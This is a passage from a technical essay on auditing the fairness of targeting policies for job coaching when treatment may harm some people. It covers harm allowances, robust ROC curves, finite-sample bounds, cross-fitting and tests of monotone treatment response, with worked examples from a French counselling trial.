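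The search is awkward because harm appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each rate. If we fix the total number of responders in a group, the number of non-responders is fixed too, so both denominators are constants and each rate changes in proportion to the harm in each cell. Finding the best allocation of harm is then a linear programme, which software solves quickly even with thousands of cells. We repeat this for a range of possible totals and keep the best answer. If the weights involve only one of the two rates in a group, a change of variables reduces the whole search to a single linear programme.

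The problem still separates by group, so the auditor solves it for each group and adds the results. For a simple gap in one rate, this gives the same answer as Proposition 5.

### Curves for rankings

An office's cutoff for coaching may change from year to year with its budget. To judge a score at every cutoff, analysts of ordinary classifiers plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate (1 − TNR) as the cutoff moves. The further the curve lies above the diagonal, the better the score separates the two classes.

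Under MTR, an auditor can draw one such curve for each group. With an allowance above zero, each curve widens into a band, which Kallus and Zhou call a robust ROC curve. The office's score has only two values, so only one cutoff treats some people but not everyone. At B = 0.05, the point for group 1, written as (false positive rate, true positive rate), lies between (0.47, 0.67) and (0.44, 0.83). The point for group 2 lies between (0.51, 0.40) and (0.49, 0.60). These two ends are on opposite sides of the diagonal, so the score may do slightly better or slightly worse than chance for group 2.

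If the bands of two groups do not overlap, the score separates responders from non-responders better in one group than in the other, for any pattern of harm within the allowance. If the bands overlap, the score might work equally well in both groups, but the overlap does not prove that it does. The two full curves may be unable to coincide, because different points in a band may require different patterns of harm. Kallus and Zhou warn that the edges of a band may not be possible ROC curves.

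Two groups can have identical ROC curves but different error rates, because the same cutoff may fall at a different point on each curve. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) therefore proposed the xROC curve, which plots one group's true positive rate against the other group's false positive rate at the same cutoff. The area under it, the xAUC, is the probability that a random responder from the first group ranks above a random non-responder from the second, with ties counting as half.

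In the office, under MTR, a responder from group 1 ranks above a non-responder from group 2 with probability 0.65, while a responder from group 2 ranks above a non-responder from group 1 with probability only 0.52. At B = 0.05, the first probability is between 0.576 and 0.674 and the second is between 0.465 and 0.579. Group 1's responders still have an advantage of at least 0.026 in every population that the allowance permits. The ranges alone do not show this, because they overlap slightly. It follows from the joint calculation, since the difference between the two probabilities is half the difference between the TPR gap and the TNR gap, which that calculation has already shown to be positive.

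A reviewer of Kallus and Zhou's paper found the robust curves too pessimistic and hard to interpret. For a policy with a known cutoff, the bounds on the gap are easier to read and give a direct answer. The cross-group curves are more useful when several offices with different budgets share one score, or when caseworkers see the score before using their own judgement.

### The French job-counselling trial

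Kallus and Zhou tried their method on data from a large French experiment. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) compared ordinary job-search support with two intensive programmes, one public and one private. Advisers in the public programme had about 40 clients instead of 120 and met them weekly instead of monthly. Kallus and Zhou used data on about 7,950 people, 3,385 in the public programme and the rest in the control group.

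The estimated average effect of 0.023, on an employment rate of 35.8% in the control group, is imprecise. Kallus and Zhou call it statistically significant, but Behaghel and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and significance only at the 10% level.

No office had used a targeting policy in the trial, so Kallus and Zhou audited hypothetical policies that treat everyone whose estimated τ(x) exceeds a cutoff. They estimated τ(x) with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees that split people into subsets with different treatment effects. The features included education, previous salary, region and reason for unemployment. They fitted the forest on half the data, calculated the bounds on the other half, repeated this for 50 random splits and averaged the results. They then plotted the bounds on each gap against the cutoff for several values of B.

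By nationality and gender, they found little or no disparity in the TPR. The TNR may differ considerably by nationality, gender and age. In particular, men who were not responders would be more likely to get a place than women who were not. (The paper's categories are "women" and "non-women".)

The clearest finding is that older responders would be less likely to get a place than responders under 26, with a TPR gap of up to 0.1. The xROC curves also show that a young non-responder ranks above an older responder more often than an older non-responder ranks above a young responder. Kallus and Zhou conclude that older people who would benefit could lose places to younger people who would not.

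This shows that an audit can find a disparity without assuming MTR exactly, but the evidence for this one is weak. According to Behaghel and colleagues, about 16% of participants were under 26, which leaves roughly 630 in each half of the data. At the average effect, enrolling all of them would produce about 14 additional jobs. Averaging over 50 splits removes the randomness of the split but not sampling error, and the bands account only for harm. The bands may also start from too low a level of harm, because Kallus's later analysis of the same trial found that the programme must have harmed some people.

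### Choosing the harm allowance

The same reviewer asked how to choose B. Kallus and Zhou replied that an analyst usually looks for how large a violation would overturn a conclusion, and gave job training as an example. Training is unlikely to stop someone from getting a job, so a finding is robust if overturning it takes a B of 0.05 or more.

An allowance of 5 per cent is about twice the average effect in the paper's data, which is 0.023. In a cell with that effect, if the programme harms 5 people in 100, there must be 7.3 responders in 100. Suppose every cell had that effect and the policy treated half of each group. The TPR would be 0.50 under MTR, but with B = 0.05 it could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76, and the gap between two such groups could be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.52. Almost no finding about the TPR would hold with an allowance of that size. For the office, where effects are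 larger, the same allowance does not change the sign of the gap. An allowance therefore needs to be judged relative to the programme's effect as well as in absolute terms.

The share of people harmed also depends on whether treatment means being assigned to a programme or entering it. Only 32% of those assigned to the French public programme entered it. If assignment changes nothing for people who do not enter, harm to 5% of those assigned means harm to about 16% of those who entered, which makes Kallus and Zhou's judgement look more reasonable.

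Their reply also suggested basing a value on average effects of similar interventions, knowledge of how the intervention works, and negative controls, which are comparisons where the treatment should have no effect. Average effects are of limited help because each is the share of responders minus the share harmed. A negative effect in a subgroup proves that at least that share of the subgroup was harmed, but no average effect can show that harm stays below a given level unless success or failure is rare. Knowledge of the mechanism is more promising. If the only plausible harm is that sessions take time away from applications, the office can ask how many hours the sessions take and how often clients miss interviews because of them.

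*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) replaces the single cap with two numbers, the average rate of harm and how much it varies with people's features. It recommends calibrating both from subject knowledge or historical data. It measures harm as a share of the people who would survive without treatment. For the office, the equivalent would be a share of the people who would find a job without coaching, as in the last row of the breakdown table. Experts may find this share easier to estimate than a share of everyone.

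Analysts often benchmark unobserved confounding by leaving out a known feature, as Byun and colleagues did with diabetes. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) recommends this because it is otherwise hard to judge whether a given amount of confounding is plausible. Harm has no direct equivalent, since leaving out a feature does not reveal how many people the treatment harms. Even for confounding, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks alone do not limit the real violation.

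Convenient reference points can also mislead. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) finds that a value of 1 on a popular measure of confounding usually does not mean that hidden and recorded factors matter equally, although researchers read it that way. In an audit, setting B equal to the average effect, τ, could mislead in a similar way. Because τ is already net of harm, a cell where the harmed share equals τ has two responders for every harmed person, so harm does not cancel benefit there.

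The hardest disagreement is about harm by pure chance, which counts as well as harm with a cause, such as a missed interview. The judgement that training rarely stops anyone from getting a job covers only harm with a cause. If the two outcomes of each person in the French trial were independent, with success rates of 35.8% without the programme and 38.1% with it, the programme would harm 22% of people without lowering anyone's chances. If the two outcomes were also independent within each of the office's cells, coaching would harm between 15 and 20 people in 100 in every cell. These rates are far above the breakdown value of 0.069, although the TPR gap would still be 0.13 in favour of group 1. An auditor who calls 7% unrealistic is therefore also assuming that most of the luck in finding a job would be the same with coaching as without it, and should state that assumption in the audit next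 to the breakdown value.

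## Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

The office's figures so far have been exact. A real trial gives only estimates, so each bound has sampling error. More participants would reduce that error but would not bring the bounds closer together. Under MTR the upper and lower bounds are equal, so only sampling error remains, but it can still be large.

### How precisely a trial measures the gap

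Suppose the trial had 1,000 coached and 1,000 uncoached people in each of the four cells, 8,000 in all, and its estimates happened to equal the figures in the running example. We treat it as known that half of each group has a high score. With τ_H and τ_L for the average effects among a group's high and low scorers, the TPR under MTR is

TPR = τ_H / (τ_H + τ_L)

A success rate m estimated from n people has variance m(1 − m)/n, and the variance of an effect is the sum for the two arms. For group 1's high scorers, this is (0.24 + 0.24)/1,000, or 0.00048. The delta method then treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimates. Its slopes show how much the TPR moves when one of the effects moves slightly:

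Slope for τ_H: τ_L / (τ_H + τ_L)²

Slope for τ_L: −τ_H / (τ_H + τ_L)²

Each cell contributes its squared slope times its variance.

| Group | Score | τ | Variance of τ | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | High | 0.20 | 0.00048 | 0.8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | Low | 0.05 | 0.00035 | −3.2 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | High | 0.10 | 0.00049 | 2.5 | 0.0031 |
| 2 | Low | 0.10 | 0.00045 | −2.5 | 0.0028 |

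The contributions add up to 0.0097, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.0097, or about 0.099. The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.099, or about 0.11 to 0.49. With 8,000 participants and a strong assumption, the office can say that group 1's rate is higher, but not whether the gap is modest or large. With 200 people per cell and arm, the interval would run from −0.13 to 0.73. If the true gap is 0.30, the office needs about 850 people per cell and arm, or 6,800 in all, for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

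### Small effects and unstable ratios

Both slopes have the square of the total effect in the denominator. If every effect were half as large, the slopes would double, and the office would need about four times as many people for the same precision. The need-based rate avoids this problem because it divides by the share of people in need (0.70 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2). With the same 8,000 people, the gap in that rate has a standard error of 0.011, about a ninth of the standard error of the TPR gap.

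If both cells of a group had the average effect and success rates of the French counselling trial, again with 1,000 people per cell and arm, the TPR would be 0.50. Its delta-method interval would be 0.50 ± 0.65, which is wider than the range of possible values. The method's linear approximation would also be poor, because the total effect in the denominator would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

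A safer method avoids division. The TPR is at most c exactly when the average of (Z − c) × R is at most zero, where R is 1 for responders and 0 for everyone else. The auditor tests this for many values of c and keeps those the test does not reject. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* inverts tests in this way for ratios whose denominator the data do not determine. Under MTR, the auditor tests whether τ_H − c(τ_H + τ_L) is zero. For group 1, this gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.94, close to the delta method's 0.68 to 0.92. For the group with French-sized effects, it rules out neither 0 nor 1.

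### Why plugging in estimates makes the bounds too narrow

Without MTR, the bounds contain minima and maxima. For instance, the upper limit on harm in a cell is the smaller of m₀ and 1 − m₁. The obvious "plug-in" estimate of this limit is the smaller of the two estimated rates. It is too low on average, because the smaller estimate tends to be one that fell below its true value by chance.

The bias is worst for group 1's high scorers, because m₀ and 1 − m₁ are both 0.40. With 1,000 people per arm, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, and the smaller estimate is 0.391 on average. With 20 people per arm, it is about 0.34 on average. Averaging over many small cells does not remove the bias, because it goes in the same direction in each cell. The bias also affects the lower limit on harm, max(0, −τ). If the true effect in a cell is zero, the estimated effect will be negative half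 the time, and the plug-in estimate of the limit will then be positive even though the data do not prove harm.

An auditor with many features would use machine learning to predict the success rates instead of counting people in cells. Kallus describes a further problem with this approach. Errors in the predicted rates carry over into the plug-in bound, and with flexible models these errors usually shrink more slowly as the sample grows than the error in a simple average does. A standard error that reflects only the spread of the predictions therefore misses much of the uncertainty.

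### Corrected scores and cross-fitting

Kallus's remedy uses one part of the data to choose between the candidates and another to measure the chosen one. It also corrects the model's predictions with observed outcomes. Let W be 1 for people whom the trial's lottery assigned to coaching, e the probability of that assignment, and Y the observed outcome. With hats for the model's predictions, each person gets two corrected scores:

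s₁ = m̂₁(x) + (W / e) · (Y − m̂₁(x))

s₀ = m̂₀(x) + ((1 − W) / (1 − e)) · (Y − m̂₀(x))

Suppose the true success rate with coaching is 0.60, the model predicts 0.55, and half the people are assigned coaching by lottery. A coached person who finds a job gets s₁ = 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.45, a coached person who does not gets −0.55, and an uncoached person gets 0.55. The average score is 0.60, which equals the true rate, so the correction has removed the model's error. A single score can lie outside 0 to 1 because only the average is used to estimate the success rate.

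The auditor divides the participants into, say, five parts and fits the model on four of them. For each person in the fifth, the auditor uses the model to predict which candidate is smaller, m₀ or 1 − m₁. The person's score for the upper limit on harm is s₀ if the prediction is m₀, and 1 − s₁ if it is 1 − m₁. After repeating this with each part held out in turn, the auditor averages the scores and calculates the standard error from their spread. This rotation, called cross-fitting, prevents the noise that influenced the choice of candidate from also influencing the measurement.

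In a trial, the office knows e. With ordinary records it would have to estimate e, and it would still need ignorability and overlap. The error left after the correction is then proportional to the product of the two models' errors. It is typically enough for each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the n^(−1/2) of a simple average.

### Near-ties and the margin condition

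The model may still choose the wrong candidate for some people. This matters little if the candidates are nearly equal there, and if few people are in that position. A margin condition makes this precise. With f(x) for the difference between the candidates, Kallus requires, for every t > 0,

P(0 < |f(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t / t₀)^α

A larger α means fewer near-ties. If f has a bounded density near zero, α is 1. If there are finitely many cells, α is infinite, because there is a smallest non-zero difference.

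If the model's estimate of f is never wrong by more than δ, the model can choose wrongly only where |f| is at most δ, and each wrong choice causes an error of at most δ. The total error in the bound is therefore at most δ · (δ / t₀)^α. With α = 1, t₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, wrong choices are possible for at most 10% of people, and the bound is wrong by at most 0.005.

Exact ties are harder to handle. Among group 1's high scorers, either choice gives the correct average of 0.40, but Kallus's theorem on confidence intervals does not cover a tie unless the model also estimates the difference as exactly zero. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) explains that noise determines which tied solution the estimator uses, so its error may not approach a normal distribution, however large the sample. Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values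 of Conditional Linear Programs*, show that a continuous feature generally removes the problem, because the share of people exactly at a tie is then zero. This would probably apply to an employment office that recorded the raw score instead of just "high" or "low".

### Errors that only widen the bounds

If the model picks the wrong candidate for many people, the auditor measures the larger one where the smaller was correct, and the upper limit on harm comes out too high. Wrong choices also make the lower limit, max(0, −τ), too low. The bounds are then wider than necessary but still valid. Kallus calls this double validity. It holds as long as either e or the predicted success rates are right, and a lottery guarantees that e is right. Kallus therefore used plain linear regressions for the French trial, since a crude model could at worst widen the bounds.

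*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference* gives intervals that, in a trial with known e, are valid in large samples however inaccurate the model is, and it needs no margin condition. In the simplest form of the method, the analyst fits the model on one half of the data and scores the other half, so every choice is fixed before the measurement begins. Khandamiryan and Semenova's method needs a margin condition and a model that converges to the truth, but it estimates the sharp bound as precisely as the data permit. The first method seems better for an audit that others will contest, because they cannot overturn its bounds by showing that the model is inaccurate.

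### Extending the method to the TPR

Kallus's method estimates averages, such as the share of people harmed, whereas the TPR is a ratio. Its upper bound in one group is N / (N + U), where N is the largest possible share of treated responders and U is the smallest possible share of untreated responders. The model now determines which of B, m₀ and 1 − m₁ is smallest in each treated cell, and whether τ or 0 is larger in each untreated cell.

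Corrected scores give each person i in the group a value N_i and a value U_i, whose averages estimate N and U. The delta method then turns them into one term per person:

[U · (N_i − N) − N · (U_i − U)] / (N + U)²

The standard error is the standard deviation of these terms divided by the square root of the number of people. If the trial sampled people from the group at random, this also accounts for uncertainty in the cell shares, which the calculation for the office ignored. Double validity also holds here, because a wrong choice can only raise N or lower U, and both raise the upper bound. Similarly, a wrong choice can only reduce the lower bound.

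In *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) derive such a correction for a related ratio, the share of treated people with a given outcome who would not have had it without treatment. Their denominator is simpler because it is an observed rate. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use an earlier trial to bound the effect of a new prediction model on outcomes such as survival. They estimate the model's accuracy for each subgroup and allow for the estimation error, whereas previous work assumed that the accuracy was known in advance.

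Byun and colleagues, whose Paxlovid audit bounded the need-based rate, tested how much the correction matters. They generated 100 artificial datasets of 4,000 to 20,000 people with known true treatment rates, and set the strength of hidden confounding to γ = 1.5. The corrected bounds contained the true rates significantly more often than the plug-in bounds did. Both methods used intervals of the same width, calculated from the corrected estimates, so the difference came from where the bounds were centred. The simulation used one simple design with two features, and the size of the advantage will vary elsewhere.

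Byun and colleagues also describe a simpler option that requires no margin condition. The auditor averages each candidate over the whole group, gives each average its own interval, and takes the tighter bound. With two candidates, each interval must have 97.5% confidence to keep 95% overall. The bounds are usually wider because the auditor no longer chooses between candidates separately at each feature value.

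### Confidence intervals for a value or for a range

A 95% confidence interval around a pair of bounds can be designed to contain either the whole range between the true bounds or just the true value, which lies somewhere in that range. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that an interval for just the true value can be shorter. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one of its ends, so only an error at that end could make the interval miss it. The auditor can then extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96.

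This fails if the range is narrow. As Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains, the interval would shrink when an assumption became slightly weaker. Under exact MTR, the office's interval is 0.11 to 0.49. With a harm allowance barely above zero, a multiplier of 1.645 would give 0.14 to 0.46, as if allowing for harm had made the estimate more precise. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier C that depends on the estimated width:

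Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the standard error is the larger of the two bounds' standard errors. C is 1.96 when the range has zero width and falls towards 1.645 as the range widens. The table applies this to the office's TPR gap, with 1,000 people per cell and arm.

| Harm allowance B | Range with unlimited data | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the whole range |
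|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (MTR) | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.60 |

At B = 0.05, unlimited data would show that group 1 has the higher rate, but a sample of 8,000 people is too small to show this. With this sample, the lower end of the interval for the gap reaches zero at B = 0.032, less than half the breakdown value of 0.069. An audit should report both 0.032 and 0.069, because a larger trial could raise the first towards the second but not beyond it.

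Stoye found that Imbens and Manski's general result relies on the unstated condition that the estimate of the width becomes unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. This condition holds for averages with missing data but fails in many other cases. Stoye's alternative treats a very small estimated width as zero when choosing the multipliers. Its interval can also be empty if the estimated lower bound is far above the estimated upper bound, which is a sign that the assumptions are false.

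Zhang, Wang and Miao compared intervals of each kind in 1,000 simulated trials of 2,000 people in which monotonicity was false. When the true value was at the lower bound, the interval that assumed monotonicity averaged 0.128 in width and never contained that value. The Imbens–Manski interval averaged 0.300 in width and contained it 95.6% of the time, while the interval for the whole range averaged 0.313. They warn that coverage can fall below 95% if the margin condition fails badly, and suggest using coarser feature categories in that case, although this widens the bounds.

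They also analysed a real trial in which 233 patients gargled with liquorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat after surgery. The trial implies that liquorice would have prevented the sore throat in at least 71% of the patients who used sugar water and had a sore throat an hour and a half after reaching the recovery unit. Using the patients' features raised this lower bound to 73%, but the 95% interval reached down to 58%. With so few patients, sampling error mattered much more than how tight the bound was.

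### Several groups and cutoffs

An audit usually involves more than one gap. Five age groups make ten pairs, and testing each pair at ten possible cutoffs makes 100 comparisons. Under MTR, if all the true gaps were zero, about five of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of comparisons. The office's gap of 0.30 would remain statistically significant after this correction with up to 21 comparisons, but not with 100.

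Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the comparisons overlap, as they do at neighbouring cutoffs, where the policies treat mostly the same people. A multiplier bootstrap accounts for this overlap. The auditor multiplies each person's deviation from the average score by a random number, using the same number in every comparison, and records the largest standardised result. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile replaces the usual multiplier. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference* uses this method to select the tightest of several valid bounds without overstating confidence, and extends it to ratios if the number of candidates stays fixed as the sample grows. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples people and recalculates everything, is not guaranteed to be valid for bounds that contain maxima and minima, according to *As Good as it Gets* (2026).

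Checking whether two groups' separate intervals overlap can also miss differences that show up in an interval for the gap itself. For the office under MTR, the separate intervals would stop overlapping only if the estimated gap exceeded 0.27, while an interval for the gap excludes zero once the estimated gap reaches 0.19.

### A working procedure

1. Before looking at the outcomes, fix the policy, the groups, the cutoffs and the harm allowances. If the policy learned from the trial, audit it on participants whom its developers did not use.
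2. Calculate the expected standard error of each gap from plausible success rates. If the average effects are too small for a useful TPR, report the jobs added per 100 members instead.
3. Fit the success rates by cross-fitting, and check how many people are close to a tie. If there are many, use coarser features or a single split of the data.
4. Calculate corrected scores for the numerator and denominator of each bound. Combine them with the delta method, or by testing candidate values if the denominator is within a few standard errors of zero.
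5. State whether each interval covers the true gap or its whole range, and choose the multiplier accordingly.
6. Adjust for all the comparisons made, including those that found nothing.
7. Report the estimated bounds next to their confidence intervals, and the breakdown value both with and without sampling error.

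## Testing monotonicity against data

A trial can show that a treatment harms somebody, which would refute MTR, but no trial can show that it harms nobody. Kallus and Zhou are therefore only half right to describe MTR as "not actually testable".

### What a trial would look like under MTR

If MTR holds, everyone who would succeed without treatment would also succeed with it, so treatment cannot lower the success rate of any subgroup defined by features recorded before the lottery. In symbols, τ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, so one subgroup with a negative average effect refutes MTR.

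Monotonicity can fail even where τ(x) is zero or more. The trial's results there could have come from a population with no harmed people, or from one with some harmed people and at least as many responders. All four of the office's cells pass the test, yet coaching could be harming 40 of every 100 high scorers.

More detailed features can reveal harm that is not visible in a broad subgroup. Suppose the office also knew which of group 2's low scorers were already applying for jobs every week, and that they made up half the cell.

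| Group 2, low scorers | Success rate without coaching | Success rate with coaching | τ(x) | Harmed people per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not applying weekly | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 to 20 |
| Applying weekly | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 10 to 40 |
| Whole cell | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 to 30 |

Coaching must harm at least 10% of the people who were already applying, which is at least 5% of the cell. The cell must also contain at least 15 responders per 100 people instead of 10. If coaching harms as few people as is consistent with the trial data, group 2's TPR is 10/25, or 0.40, and the gap is 0.40 instead of the 0.30 calculated under MTR.

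The harm allowance for the weekly applicants must now be at least 0.10. If the auditor applies 0.10 to everyone, the TPR could be 0.57 in both groups, so the auditor can no longer conclude from the trial that group 1's rate is higher. If the auditor allows 0.10 for the weekly applicants and 0.05 for everyone else, the gap is still at least 0.17.

### Bounds on the share harmed

To measure how badly MTR fails, Kallus uses the share of a population whom the treatment harms, which he calls the fraction negatively affected. Averaging the limits on harm over all feature values gives its sharp bounds:

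E[max(0, −τ(X))] ≤ P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0) ≤ E[min(m₀(X), 1 − m₁(X))]

The lower bound is the test of monotone treatment response (MTR). It is zero if the treatment has no negative effect in any subgroup, and positive otherwise. The two bounds are equal only if the features perfectly predict the outcome in at least one arm for practically everyone.

In Kallus's simulation, the features can become predictive enough to determine that the share harmed is 0.25. But an auditor who split the population by one feature at a time would find an average effect of zero in every subgroup, because the harm shows up only in subgroups defined by two particular features of the seven.

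If coaching lowers nobody's chances, τ(x) is never negative, so the test would miss harm that occurs by pure chance, whatever features are chosen. The test can therefore detect harm only where it outweighs help in some identifiable subgroup.

### The French trial, three years later

Economists have often assumed MTR for job training. *Supercompliers* (2022) cites work by Lee, which assumes that assignment to Job Corps, an American training programme, does not lower employment. Kallus and Zhou likewise considered MTR reasonable for interventions that provide a benefit, and used a trial of French job counselling as their case study. In 2022 Kallus used data from the same trial to bound the harm.

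| | Kallus and Zhou (2019) | Kallus (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Standard support and public counselling | Standard support, public counselling and private counselling |
| Outcome | Employment | Employment within six months |
| Features | Twelve, including education, past salary and region; the authors left out some that an agency would be unlikely to use for fairness reasons | All the pre-trial features that Behaghel and colleagues tabulated |
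| Model for τ(x) | Causal forest | Linear regression |
| Odds in the lottery | Ignored differences between regions | Treated as known |
| Harm | At most an assumed share B | Bounded from the data |

Without features, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is zero for moves from standard support to private counselling, from standard support to public counselling, and from private to public counselling. Kallus finds that, with features, both the lower bound and the lower end of its confidence interval are above zero for all three moves. He concludes that each move must harm some people.

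Only the move from standard support to public counselling is directly relevant to the 2019 audit. The move from private to public counselling replaces one programme with another. Its average effect is slightly positive, so a policymaker might switch to save money, but some people would miss out on a job they would have got with private counselling.

A poor model is unlikely to have produced these results, because with Kallus's cross-fitting, wrong predictions tend to lower the bound and so hide harm. The evidence is still statistical, and Kallus examined several moves, but each confidence interval covers only one bound.

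Taken at face value, the finding rules out the results that Kallus and Zhou calculated under exact MTR, but their wider bounds can still hold if B is large enough.

B applies to each group of people with the same features, so it must be larger when harm is concentrated in a few groups. If counselling harmed 1% of all participants and everyone harmed belonged to the same tenth of the population, it would harm 10% of that tenth, so B would have to be at least 0.10. A revised audit should therefore look for the most negative τ(x) before choosing B. Kallus says it is hard to tell who is harmed, but suggests starting by comparing the characteristics of people whose estimated effect is zero or negative with everyone else's.

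### Weak tests and too many subgroups

A trial's chance of detecting harm depends on the size of the harm and the number of people in the affected subgroup. If the trial had 1,000 coached and 1,000 uncoached people in each of the office's cells, group 2's low-scoring cell would include about 500 coached and 500 uncoached weekly applicants. The estimated effect on these applicants would have a standard error of 0.03. If the true effect is −0.10, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it about 95% of the time. If coaching lowers their success rate only from 0.40 to 0.38, the test detects the harm 16% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the office would need about 7,400 people per arm in this subgroup alone.

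An auditor rarely knows in advance which subgroup to test. If coaching had no effect on anyone and the auditor tested 20 separate subgroups, the chance of at least one false refutation of MTR would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk but reduces each test's power. The chance of detecting the effect of −0.10 falls to 78% with ten subgroups and 52% with a hundred.

With many features, a better approach is to let a model choose one subgroup. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that dividing people into those whom treatment helps on average and those whom it harms on average is enough to reach the sharp lower bound. The auditor can predict these two subgroups from half of the data, then compare success rates in the other half by counting. If the model found exactly the weekly applicants, this single test would detect the effect 76%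 of the time, however many features the model had searched.

Skipping the second step can push the lower bound above the true rate of harm. In one of Liang and Wu's simulations, with 500 people, the treatment harmed only 0.1% of them. Putting a nearest-neighbour model's predictions straight into the formula for the lower bound gave 2.5% on average. Using the same model only to form subgroups, and then counting, gave 0.1%. In another simulation, the average effect was positive but the treatment harmed 19.7% of people. Counting in subgroups chosen by a random forest gave a lower bound of 16.7%, compared with zero when no features were used.

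Liang and Wu also analysed an HIV trial that compared a combination of two drugs with one of them alone. The good outcome was a rise in the patient's count of CD4 immune cells after about 20 weeks, and the combination increased the share of patients with this outcome by 11.9 percentage points. Without patient features, the share harmed was between 0 and 43.6%. Using the features narrowed the estimated range to between 0.4% and 31.8%, and the confidence interval included zero. They conclude that there is no evidence of harm. However, the confidence interval is also consistent with harm to up to 35% of patients, so the result gives little support to MTR.

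Tests across different amounts of treatment can be just as inconclusive. Under MTR, average outcomes cannot fall as people get more training. *Testing Monotonicity of Mean Potential Outcomes in a Continuous Treatment* (2021) tests this for hours spent in a training programme. Between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, and between 2,000 and 3,000, the tests reject neither the hypothesis that average outcomes rise with extra hours nor the hypothesis that they fall. An auditor who tested only the first hypothesis might mistake the failure to reject it for support for MTR.

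### Outcomes with more than two levels

Recording more than success or failure makes MTR easier to refute. Suppose the office distinguishes full-time from part-time jobs. Among group 1's high scorers, coaching raises the share with any job from 0.40 to 0.60, as before, but lowers the share with a full-time job from 0.30 to 0.25. At least 5 people in 100 must then be people who would work full-time without coaching but not with it, and at least 20 in 100 must be people who would have a job only with coaching. The trial therefore proves that coaching harms some people in this cell and helps others, which it could not do with a yes-or-no outcome.

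In general, MTR requires that at every threshold, the share of people who reach it is at least as high with treatment as without. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Kallus's lower bound on the share harmed for such outcomes takes the largest fall at any threshold for each feature value and averages these falls across feature values. A fall at one threshold does not show what happens at another. For example, people who move from full-time to part-time work still have a job, so this harm does not refute MTR for the outcome that the office audits.

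*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of MTR that works for numerical outcomes such as earnings and needs no large-sample approximation. It builds on the classical randomisation test, which assumes that treatment affects nobody, simulates the lottery many times, and counts how often the difference between the arms is as large as the real one. The paper proves that many one-sided versions of this test remain valid if treatment helps some people and harms none. Benefits can only raise outcomes in the treated arm, so they make a surprisingly low result there even rarer.

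The method also gives a minimum number of people harmed. Caughey and colleagues applied it to a study of benzene and chromosome damage, matching 20 exposed people with 20 similar unexposed people and treating exposure as if it were randomly assigned. With 90% confidence, exposure harms, or would harm, at least 15 of the 40. The confidence limits for different sizes of harm hold simultaneously, so they need no correction for multiple tests. The method is less informative for yes-or-no outcomes, because the only evidence is then the difference in success rates.

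### Can the lottery itself reveal harm?

Even when the average effect is positive, the results contain weak evidence of harm for an auditor concerned only with the people in the trial. *Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) illustrates this with a doctor who offers three of six smokers a payment for quitting. Two of these three quit, as does one of the other three. These success rates are consistent with the payment harming zero, one or two of the six. But of the 20 ways to choose which three patients are offered the payment, 8 would produce the doctor's results if it harms nobody, 6 if it harms one patient and 12 if it harms two. The most likely number of harmed patients is therefore two.

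Christy and Kowalski themselves call such evidence weak. In a trial with 612 pregnant smokers, 8% quit without payment and 23% with it. Their best estimate was that payment harmed nobody, but plausible values went as high as 12%. They also calculated that with the same average effect but a quit rate of 36% without payment, the best estimate would have been that payment harmed 36% of the women.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) explains this jump. In large samples, the estimate is almost always at one end of the range that the success rates allow. It is at the lower end if both rates are on the same side of one half, and at the upper end if a positive effect raises the rate from below one half to above it. For group 2 as a whole, with rates of 0.35 and 0.45, the method would estimate no harm, although the split by weekly applications proves that coaching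 harms at least 2.5% of the group.

Tests based on the same idea do little better. Chen and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a treatment does not both help some people and harm others. They prove that a test of this hypothesis at the 5% level detects a violation at most 12.6% of the time, on average over populations similar to the one it targets. With 100 people, at least five of them helped and five harmed, the figure is at most 5.06%, so the test is hardly better than rejecting the hypothesis at random 5% of the time. An auditor should not use such a test to defend MTR.

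### Evidence from outside the trial

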